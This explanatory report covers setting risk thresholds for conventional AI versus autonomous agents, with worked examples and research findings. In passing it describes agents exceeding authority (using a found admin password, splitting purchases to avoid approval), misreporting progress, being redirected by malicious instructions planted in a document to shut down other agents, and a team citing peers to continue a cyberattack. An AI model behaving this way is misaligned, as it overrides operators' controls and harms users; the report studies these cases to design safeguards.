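# Setting separate risk thresholds for conventional AI systems and autonomous AI agents

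## What a risk threshold is and what makes an AI system an agent

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk an organisation or regulator will accept from a system before it requires more safeguards or keeps the system out of use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, but they are much newer in artificial intelligence (AI). Most current AI thresholds suit systems that give a person something to check, such as a prediction or a draft. An AI agent instead pursues a goal by taking actions itself, sometimes hundreds in a row, and people review few of them. Writers on the subject use the same few words for different things, so anyone asking whether agents need their own thresholds has to define the terms first.

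### Risk, tolerance and threshold

Risk has two parts, the likelihood of a harm and its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this convention, and most writers on AI follow it. If parents lend the family car to a daughter who passed her driving test last month, she is quite likely to scrape the bumper, which would cost a few hundred pounds. A crash that puts somebody in hospital is unlikely but would be far worse. The risk of lending her the car includes both possibilities.

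The parents' risk tolerance is the amount and kind of risk they are willing to bear. They want her to be able to get to work, so they will accept scrapes and a very small chance of a serious crash, which they could rule out only by keeping the car locked up. NIST likewise defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives".

A tolerance like the parents' is still too vague to check anything against. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, in likelihood and severity, above which the arrangement is not acceptable as it stands. Suppose the parents set the threshold at a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a crash that seriously injures someone (all figures about the car are invented). If their best estimate of the risk is 1 in 400, something has to change before she drives. She might still get the car after more lessons or with conditions.

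*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples of thresholds from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, with neither label applying in between. The units matter as much as the numbers, because a limit per flight-hour permits more total risk the more hours an airline flies, while a limit per plant-year permits each plant the same annual risk however much it operates.

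Not everyone separates tolerance from threshold. Koessler and colleagues list NIST's "risk tolerances" as another name for risk thresholds, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that some scholars see real differences among such terms while others treat them as mostly synonymous. The distinction is useful when comparing two kinds of system, because a tolerance belongs to the people who bear the risk or answer for it, while a threshold applies to a system or an activity. The parents could have one tolerance and still wonder whether the car and a motorbike should have the same threshold.

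### Rules that someone can apply

Nobody can read the probability of a serious crash off a dashboard, so the parents need rules about things they can see.

One of these could be about the car. If they conclude that crashes above 90 miles an hour are nearly always serious, they might decide that any car able to go faster needs a speed limiter before their daughter drives it. This is a capability threshold, a stated ability that, once reached, calls for more safeguards or a halt. They can apply it to a car that has never been driven. In AI, the ability belongs to a model, the trained program at the core of the system, and might be finding and exploiting security holes without expert help.

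Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Their example of a risk threshold is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from risk factors to harm. They use it to identify the abilities at which the risk would cross the threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back under. Those abilities become the capability threshold, and reaching them triggers the safeguards.

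They recommend that companies then rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to train or release a model. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but estimates of risk from AI are highly unreliable, and tests of what a model can do are easier to run. Most companies have set capability thresholds without first setting risk thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of the most advanced models set out when they would add safeguards or stop. In the car example, parents who pick 90 miles an hour without deciding how much risk they can bear can't tell whether 90 is too high. Koessler and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether AI companies' capability thresholds keep risk to an acceptable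 level.

Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards, but they acknowledge that this definition is not universal and may confuse readers. A narrower definition, with the ability as the trigger and the safeguards as the response, is easier to work with. Some laws use a cruder trigger, training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train the model. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models in a "systemic risk" class if their training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

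The parents' other rule depends on how much their daughter drives, whatever the car can do. Suppose new drivers have a serious crash about once in every two million miles. At that rate, driving 2,000 miles a year carries a one in 1,000 chance of a serious crash, which is the most the parents will accept. They might therefore ask for an extra safeguard, such as an advanced course, once she drives more than that. This is a usage threshold, meaning a stated degree of reliance, access or permission that calls for more safeguards regardless of the system's abilities. A company crosses one when it first lets an AI system change payment records that the system could previously only read.

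The term "usage threshold" is less established than the others, but the idea has support. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, and participants generally agreed that different thresholds should be based on different measures, including the deployment context and the system's level of autonomy. They also agreed that not every threshold needs to be about the model. The survey is weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea at all, because it did not explicitly ask whether they were appropriate, and some participants volunteered doubts.

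An operating limit takes effect while the system runs. A speed limiter that holds the car at 70 is an operating limit, and so is a device that stops the engine from starting once the car has done 38 miles in a week (roughly 2,000 miles a year). The parents check the car's top speed and the driver's expected mileage before they hand over the keys, but the limiter still works when they aren't watching. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a cap on spending, on the number of actions, or on the time it can run without review.

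Each figure for her mileage is justified by the one before it. The 38 miles a week come from the 2,000 a year, the 2,000 come from the one in 1,000, and the one in 1,000 comes from the risk the parents think they could accept. If they change their minds about that risk, or learn that new drivers crash twice as often as they had assumed, every later figure has to change too.

### The assistant and the agent

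A conventional AI system returns a prediction, text or a recommendation, and a person or a fixed process acts on it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document from NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, now gives an official US definition of an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step direction, "in service of a specified goal". The document's title uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to make that substitution, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

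NIST, NSA and CISA add that an agent typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffolding picks out a command in that text, runs it, and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next command. The loop repeats until the model outputs that the task is done or something stops it. The series of actions on one task is called a trajectory.

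The difference between an assistant and an agent is clearest when both are built on the same model. Suppose an engineer wants to delete customer accounts that closed more than seven years ago from her company's database. When she describes the job to an assistant, it suggests a database command. She reads the command, perhaps tries it on a copy of the data, and runs it. An agent given the same job looks up how the database is arranged, writes a command, runs it, reads the result and continues while she does other work.

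Now suppose the model leaves out the condition that restricts the deletion to old, closed accounts, which is a common human mistake. Without it, the command deletes every customer's record. The assistant only displays the command, so if the engineer notices the mistake, she has lost half a minute. The agent runs the command, and the records are gone before she has read anything. It then continues working from an empty table and may try to fix whatever the deletion broke.

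Agents can also go wrong by exceeding their authority. Suppose the database refuses the deletion because the agent lacks permission, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it. NIST, NSA and CISA call this sort of event a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. They advise organisations to assume, when designing their security, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The assistant could at worst suggest using the password, and a person would still have to use it.

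The company can build the same chain for its database as the parents did for the car. Its managers can accept an afternoon's downtime but not the permanent loss of customer records, so they set a risk threshold of one chance in 1,000 per year of such a loss. Their capability threshold might be a model's ability to find and use passwords it wasn't given. They would not connect a model that shows this ability in tests to the live database without stronger safeguards. Giving a model permission to delete records could be a usage threshold, regardless of its test results. As an operating limit, the database might reject any command that would delete more than 500 records unless an engineer approves it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend controls of this last kind as voluntary security practice. They advise giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections to an approved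 list where possible, and building the means to block or terminate its activity quickly.

Autonomy is a matter of degree, so many arrangements fall between an assistant and an agent. One agent might need the engineer's approval for every command, another might need it only before changing or deleting something, and a third might run everything and send her a summary at the end of the day. A framework for bank examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) already allows for such differences. It covers controls with a human "in the loop", who usually approves an action before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in, and it includes illustrative risk tiers for agents. Researchers have also proposed scales for grading autonomy, but a product's label can overstate or understate how autonomous it is in use. An engineer who has accepted 200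 good suggestions in a row may run the next one without reading it, which brings her assistant close to being an agent.

### The numbers that NIST leaves open

An American organisation setting risk thresholds will probably start from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and risk culture; Map establishes a system's context and identifies its risks; Measure tests and tracks those risks; and Manage covers decisions about which risks to prioritise, avoid, reduce or accept. Under Map 1.5, one of the framework's numbered subcategories, organisations determine and document their risk tolerances. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, interpret this as a call to set "risk-tolerance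 thresholds", and they list agentic systems among the issues for future versions of their own guidance. The framework gives no numerical thresholds and "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where a sector has no established guidelines, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST does come close to a qualitative threshold when it says that development and deployment should cease safely where, for instance, severe harms are actually occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation shows that the risk remaining after safeguards does not exceed its tolerance, which it cannot do until it has set one. NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor for public comment in December.

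So the company with the database has to set its own numerical thresholds for the assistant and the agent, and decide whether they should be the same.

There is a decent case for applying the same risk threshold to both systems. A customer whose records are lost is equally badly off whether an engineer or an agent ran the command, so it would be odd for the company to accept more of that harm from one than from the other. But the two systems share a model, so a threshold based on training compute, or on a test of the model without its tools, gives the same result for both. If the assistant passes, so does the agent, even though only the agent can delete the records without the engineer running the command. The company could therefore set one risk threshold for the loss of records and still need different usage thresholds and operating limits to keep each system below it.

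## Finding where thresholds made for conventional AI fail for agents

Suppose the company already had a threshold for its assistant that allowed at most one suggested command in 100 to contain an error that would damage data. (All figures about the company are invented.) This was sensible because an engineer reads every command before running it. If she catches nine bad commands out of ten, at most one command in 1,000 damages data. The company now wants to run the same model as an agent. The model still gets 99 commands in 100 right, so it still meets the threshold.

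To find out whether the threshold still protects the database, the managers can answer five questions, first for the assistant and then for the agent:

1. What unit does the threshold use?
2. Who checks the output before it takes effect?
3. What can the system touch?
4. Can anyone undo the harm?
5. Does the system change after its assessment?

When the two answers differ, the threshold may depend on something that was true of the assistant but not of the agent. The managers then have to change the threshold or add another.

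### Errors per command and errors per job

The old threshold is set per command, which suits the assistant because the engineer usually wants one command at a time. But an agent might run 50 commands to finish one job, and the company cares whether the whole job damages the database.

Call the chance that one step fails p. The chance that it succeeds is then 1 − p. If the steps are independent, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that two steps both succeed is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n steps all succeed is (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one step has failed, and the chance of that is

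1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 50, the agent has a 39.5% chance of at least one failure. When the assistant suggests one command with the same error rate and the engineer checks it, the chance that a bad command gets through is 0.1%. Both systems meet the threshold of one bad command in 100.

Only part of the difference comes from the number of steps. If the engineer checked all 50 of the agent's commands as reliably as she checks the assistant's, the chance of at least one bad command getting through would be 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. Going from one command to 50 multiplies the risk by about 49, and removing her review multiplies it by another eight. For the job's risk to return to 0.1% without her review, the agent would have to fail on only about one command in 50,000.

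The threshold depended on the engineer, although she was not mentioned in it. Agents usually take most steps without such a person. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue as a problem, so even when a person approves each action, it may be optimistic to assume that they catch 90% of errors.

Choosing a new unit takes care because many of an agent's actions can't hurt anyone directly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only two, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

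The company might likewise find that only ten of its agent's 50 commands write to the database. Counting only those ten lowers the estimated chance of at least one damaging error from 39.5% to 9.6%. The agent's exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could cause harm. Ten may be too few, though, because a command that only reads can still lead to damage if the agent misreads the result and acts on it later.

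Published thresholds can have the same weakness. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes one of its thresholds in enough detail to audit. It is based on the share of test trials in which a model reveals personal data, such as an email address, that somebody has put into its context (the text it is working from). The worst grade starts at 60%. An early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in none of the trials when the prompt included no examples of such a disclosure, in 51% with one example, and in 84% with three.

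That is useful to know about a chatbot. But an agent that answers 1,000 customer emails a day and leaks an address in 1% of them would leak ten addresses a day, even though its leak rate is far below 60%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that in regulated settings a single leak may justify a higher severity, whatever the rate.

### Where the formula misleads

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula and state that it requires constant accuracy, independent steps and no self-correction. They found that accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks and that models may correct their mistakes.

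For example, a database will often reject a malformed command with an error message, and the agent can then rewrite the command. If the agent repaired four in five of its errors before they did damage, the effective p would be 0.2%, and the chance of damage over 50 steps would fall to 9.5%.

The company shouldn't assume a repair rate that high without testing. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. These results show that agents can have the evidence they need and still continue without correcting an error. They don't measure how often agents recover from errors, because every run in the sample had failed. An AI model also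 annotated the runs without a human check on its consistency.

Failures can also come in clusters. An agent might misunderstand how the database is arranged in one job out of 100 and get all 50 commands wrong, but make no errors in the other 99. Each command still fails 1% of the time on average, but only 1% of jobs go wrong, compared with 39.5% under the formula. Those jobs are much worse, with 50 bad commands instead of one or two. The formula then overstates how often harm occurs and understates how severe it is, and a risk threshold depends on both. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, suggests that real agents' errors tend to cluster. It treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law, and describes runs that tend to go either well or badly off course, for reasons researchers cannot yet reliably predict.

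The formula can also be too optimistic, especially if p comes from short tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 runs, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Assuming independence, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist with a wrong tool call or hypothesis. Averaged over all ten models, however, success hardly changed between long and very long tasks (50.5% and 52.1%), although the formula would predict a further fall.

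In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that a curve based on the formula fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Even so, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The models were dated and the tasks artificial, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the numbers.

For the company, 39.5% is a first estimate. It is good enough to show a problem with the old threshold, but the managers should replace the estimate with the share of whole jobs that go wrong in tests.

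### Access, repair and change

The assistant can affect only the engineer's screen. To answer the same question for the agent, the managers need a list of the actions it can take. A list of its tools isn't enough, because a single connection to GitHub, a service that stores code, can let an agent both read proposed changes and add its own code. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) therefore bases its framework on actions, such as making payments, publishing official messages, running code and managing access controls.

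Suppose the list shows that the company's agent can email customers. The agent could then mistakenly tell 3,000 people that their accounts have closed, without damaging any data. Lowering the permitted rate of damaging commands would not reduce this risk, because that threshold covers a different harm. The company needs a separate threshold for mistaken emails.

The managers also have to ask what they could undo. The engineer can ignore a bad suggestion. Once an agent has acted, a backup might restore the deleted records, but it can't recall an email or a payment. Wang and colleagues note that when current software rolls an agent back to an earlier point, the agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. Rolling back may also fail to fix the problem even when nothing outside the agent has changed. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have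 been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have failed in the same way.

The same error is more severe when nobody can undo the harm, so an error rate that is tolerable for the assistant may be intolerable for the agent. Syed and colleagues warn that organisations keep using safeguards suited to easily verified work when they move to uses where harm is serious or irreversible, often because they deploy systems faster than they assess the risks.

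Finally, an assessment describes the system on the day of the test. The assistant will behave in much the same way until the company changes its model or instructions. An agent can behave differently with the same model if its memory or the documents it relies on change. *Agents of Chaos* (Bau Lab, 2026) describes a user who put malicious instructions into an online document that an agent had helped to write. The agent then tried to shut down other agents and shared the document with others. Syed and colleagues add that an agent's memory can carry compromised information from one session into the next.

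Such a change can happen within a single run. When the record of an agent's work gets too long, software may compress it, keeping what looks relevant to the task. According to *The Horizon Gap*, this can remove safety instructions the agent received at the start, because they may not come up again until the agent breaks them. An agent that passed a ten-step test with all its instructions in view may no longer have them at step 200.

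### Harm from steps that each pass

Even a very strict threshold for single steps can miss harm. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) argues that an agent can look harmless at each step while its trajectory as a whole is unacceptable. Koch's example is a purchasing agent that needs a person's approval for any purchase above €5,000. Suppose someone asks it for €20,000 worth of laptops and it places five orders of €4,000. Each order is within the limit, but nobody has approved the €20,000 total. An agent can do this without trying to evade the rule. Large orders wait for approval while small ones go through, so an agent trying to finish the job may keep placing small ones.

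Permissions can combine in a similar way. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can leak those records, which it couldn't do with either permission alone. For example, it can read a record in the morning and include it in an email to a supplier in the afternoon. Separate tests of its reading and its emails could both miss the problem.

An agent can also get the first step wrong and then take steps that each make sense given the one before. Suppose the agent that is deleting old closed accounts mistakes each account's opening date for its closing date. It lists the accounts with dates more than seven years ago, checks that the list is complete, and deletes them, including those of the company's longest-standing customers. A reviewer who compared each command with the agent's plan would find nothing wrong. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security,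 describes how an early mistake changes the situation in which the agent makes its later decisions, which makes further errors more likely.

Koch's paper proposes a method and contains no measurements, so it can't show how common such trajectories are. The laptop case still shows that a limit on each purchase does not limit the total. The company would need a limit on what the agent spends in a week or on one request.

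### Agents that are safe alone and unsafe together

A company may also check one agent against a risk threshold and then deploy nine as a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software. According to a summary from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical.

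Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why this happens. They gave the same software job to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating enough patients to catch 95% of cases costs too much. The result therefore showed which goal the agents had favoured.

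Programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis patients than programs built by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, so a typical team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five and one with the other two models. These figures are averages over roughly 30 runs of each arrangement.

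In another task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The company could not have predicted how a team would behave from a good result by a single agent or by a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had an AI model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they discovered the problem. The coders tended to keep to their own parts of the program, so nobody took charge of the whole, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap in the recommender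 task, where the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. It is also unclear whether models from other developers would do the same.

Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

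The agents in that study had the same task, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each served a different user while sharing a resource. They ran five models through 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue of code changes waiting for release. In each scenario they compared the team with a single agent that served every user, and teams did worse in all four settings. Teams that could not communicate failed completely in two of the settings. Letting the agents communicate narrowed the gap between the team and the single agent but did not close it.

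The group bookings show one way this happens. One user had a particular request, which in some scenarios concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team. In 94–99% of the bookings that teams completed, the booking agent had been sent the request, but it had the request in its context when it booked in only 47–67% of them. Teams honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in the agent's context and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't. These results partly reflect how the test software delivered messages, although real platforms may have similar delays.

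Paliskara and colleagues also reran bookings that had failed. With Claude Opus 5, 46% of the failed runs succeeded when they were simply run again, and 73% succeeded when a software check blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages. Putting one agent in charge of the booking led to success in 47%, so a remedy like the one that worked for the sepsis program was almost no better than rerunning the bookings.

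Better models may coordinate better. The LessWrong post *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, about research by Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5 coordinated much better than earlier models. When several Mythos 5 agents had conflicting instructions for the same code, they held a tournament to decide whose version would survive. The losers accepted the result, which ended the conflict but meant abandoning what their users had asked for. Agents can also make harmful actions look acceptable to each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, one agent cited other agents' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

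### Whether agents add only exposure

A sceptic could reply that more goes wrong with agents only because they do more. Someone who drives 20,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have a serious crash as someone who drives 2,000, but the kind of risk is the same. On this view, the company could account for the difference by stating its threshold per year instead of per command.

The sceptic is largely right about ordinary mistakes. A model that sometimes leaves a condition out of a deletion command will do so more often in 50 commands than in one. The increase comes from running more commands, and a limit set per job or per year accounts for it.

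The engineer's absence is harder to count as exposure, because the agent runs the same number of commands whether or not she checks them. The sceptic can still account for it by raising p, the chance of an error that nobody stops. But the company can't take the underlying error rate from its tests of the assistant, because the agent may behave differently. Khoo and colleagues cite three studies in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they were built on, and Koch cites another in which safe behaviour in text did not reliably carry over to tool use.

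Exposure doesn't explain the laptop orders. Every order is within the limit, so p is zero, and the formula gives zero however many orders the agent places. The sceptic could count the whole purchase as one failed occasion, but could then no longer claim that the company can keep its old test and multiply.

The clearest evidence against the sceptic is an experiment that held exposure constant. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose one of two services or waited. A group could finish all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same random number, and in others each agent saw its own. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, yet the groups with a shared number wasted much more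 capacity because their agents tended to make matching choices. Neither the number of agents nor their average behaviour explains the difference.

These failures also happen without AI. Employees split purchases to avoid asking for approval, and committees approve plans that no member has read. Companies therefore set monthly spending limits and make a named person responsible for signing off. A threshold for a model that only drafts text doesn't need such rules, so the company's existing threshold won't include them. The company can keep its risk threshold of one chance in 1,000 per year of permanently losing customer records, since that already covers a year's work by however many agents it runs, but it can no longer treat one bad command in 100 as evidence that it is meeting that threshold.

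## Classifying a system by autonomy, authority and reach

The company's managers have assessed one assistant and one agent individually. They will soon have other systems to assess, such as a customer chatbot or an agent that pays invoices, and a classification scheme would save them from starting afresh each time. They would score each system on a few properties, such as how often a person approves its actions and what it can change, and use the scores to decide which thresholds and safeguards it needs. Researchers have proposed many such schemes, and different schemes can put the same system in quite different classes.

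### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it work without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. For the engineer who wants to delete old customer accounts, the roles would look like this:

1. Operator: she plans the job and asks for help with parts of it. The agent takes no action without her say-so.
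2. Collaborator: she and the agent share the plan and the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the job, but asks for her views along the way, such as whether a disputed account counts as closed.
4. Approver: the agent works alone and comes to her only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the agent makes every decision. She can read its log and press an emergency off-switch, but she can't otherwise steer it. Some researchers argue that nobody should build such agents.

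The company's assistant is at level 1. Its agent is at level 4 if it runs most commands alone but needs the engineer's approval to delete more than 500 records.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They describe one model working at all five levels with the same tools and request. A capable agent can ask before every step, and a weak one can work alone on a simple task. So if the managers find their agent too risky at level 4, they can run it at level 3 without changing the model.

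*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework used by the oil company ExxonMobil, which grades what a system is able to do from 1 to 5 and separately grades what it may do. The permission grade can be lower than the capability grade but not higher. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole process alone, which gives it a capability of 4, but ExxonMobil allows it only level 3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. Another system has a capability of 3 but may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The two cases show that a large company can grade capability and permission separately, but the paper gives no failure rates for either system, so they don't show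 how much risk this removes.

They are harder to keep apart when measuring autonomy. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The test that Feng and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds help until the agent succeeds often enough, and grades it by how much help that took. An unreliable agent that needed a lot of help in the test could get a low autonomy level even if the company runs it with no help. To set thresholds, managers need to know how much supervision the agent gets in use.

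Anyone relying on a supplier's autonomy level also needs to know which scale it comes from. At level 2 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user and the agent share the work. At ExxonMobil, a system authorised for level 2 only gives advice. *Agents of Chaos* defines a level 2 agent as one that can send emails and run commands by itself but can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond it. In *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), level 2 actions go ahead after a delay unless somebody steps in. A supplier's "level 2" agent might therefore only give advice, or it might act whenever nobody objects in time.

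One level may not describe a whole system either. The developers of an AI model called ZGCM-1 used AI for much of the work, and nine of them rated that AI's autonomy on 11 kinds of task. According to *ZGCM-1* (2026), the AI reached level 4 of 5 for running experiments and deploying the model, but only level 2 for designing the model's architecture. These ratings are the developers' own impressions. The autonomy of the company's agent also varies by task. It reads records without asking anyone but needs approval for large deletions, so the managers should grade reading and deleting separately.

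### What the agent can change

Autonomy levels show how often a person steps in, but not how much damage the agent could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator. They use the term "agency" for what an agent is able to act on, which is close to action authority.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues with five levels of agency in a grid. At the lowest agency level, a system works only with text it is given. The next four levels add, in order, safe internal tools, read access to outside sources, the power to make changes that are easy to undo, and the power to make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

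They point out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. The engineer's approval makes a bad deletion less likely, but it won't bring the records back. Lowering autonomy therefore mostly reduces the likelihood of harm, while lowering agency mostly reduces its severity. The company could lower the agent's agency by letting it only mark accounts for deletion, with a separate program deleting them 30 days later. The agent could then work with less supervision, because the engineer would have a month to notice a mistake.

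Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5:

- autonomy
- efficacy, which is how much the agent can change and how consequential its surroundings are
- goal complexity, from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent has to balance
- generality, which is the range of tasks it can do

Each system gets a profile of separate grades, not a total score. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, at 3. But AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect nothing outside the game, while Claude gets 3. A Waymo driverless car has a lower grade than ChatGPT-3.5 for generality (2 against 3) but a higher one for efficacy (4 against 2). A threshold based only on autonomy would treat AlphaGo like Claude, and one based only on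 generality would treat the chatbot as a greater concern than the car.

The efficacy grade depends on whether the agent works in a simulated environment, a physical one or a "mediated" one, where its effects pass through a person. The company's assistant is clearly in a mediated environment. The company's agent fits none of the three, because the database is real, the records aren't physical objects, and no person stands between the agent and the records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude with tools mainly in the mediated group, while noting that it can act more directly through software. If the managers also treat their agent as mediated, the assistant gets an efficacy of 2 and the agent gets 3, a difference of only one point, although the assistant displays a deletion and the agent carries it out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer their grid as a heuristic and suggest that reversibility could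 improve it.

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, are more interested in how a system moves over time. They track who makes the decisions, how independently the system runs and who answers for the results. They also name four points at which oversight should change:

- people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples
- people can no longer follow how the system works and have to judge it by its results
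- the system's recommendations become decisions
- the behaviour of a group of systems matters more than that of each one

These are usage thresholds, because a company can cross them without changing the model. The engineer can read every command if the assistant suggests 20 a day, but not if it suggests 2,000. Engin and Hand compare their approach to body mass index, where doctors place cut-offs on a continuous scale and can move them. But they give no cut-offs and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated measures for their dimensions. Khoo and colleagues consider it hard in practice both to make such measurements and to set cut-offs.

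### Adding the scores up

Other schemes do produce a number. In Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, the number belongs to an action the agent is about to take, and not to the agent itself. An AI model, with help from a person where needed, scores the action's risk between 0 and 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. If s is the score on a dimension (averaged over the contexts that matter) and u is the weight of that dimension, the total is

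γ = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. With the sample cut-offs, the agent may go ahead below 30, needs some safeguard between 30 and 60, and must refer the action to a person at 60 or above. In one example, a web agent is about to give a user's personal data to an untrusted site to open an account. The action scores 58, so the agent first confirms the email address and the user's identity.

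An average can hide one severe risk among several mild ones. Suppose the managers score a large deletion on five equally weighted dimensions. They give it 1.0 on reversibility, because nobody could undo it, and 0.1 on each of the other four. The average is 0.28, so γ is 28 and the agent may go ahead.

Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this by also calculating how unevenly the risk is spread. This deletion scores 72 on their concentration scale of 0 to 100. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low and the concentration is high. But their sample cut-offs use only the average, so the managers would have to write a second rule, for example that no action scoring above 0.8 on any dimension goes ahead automatically.

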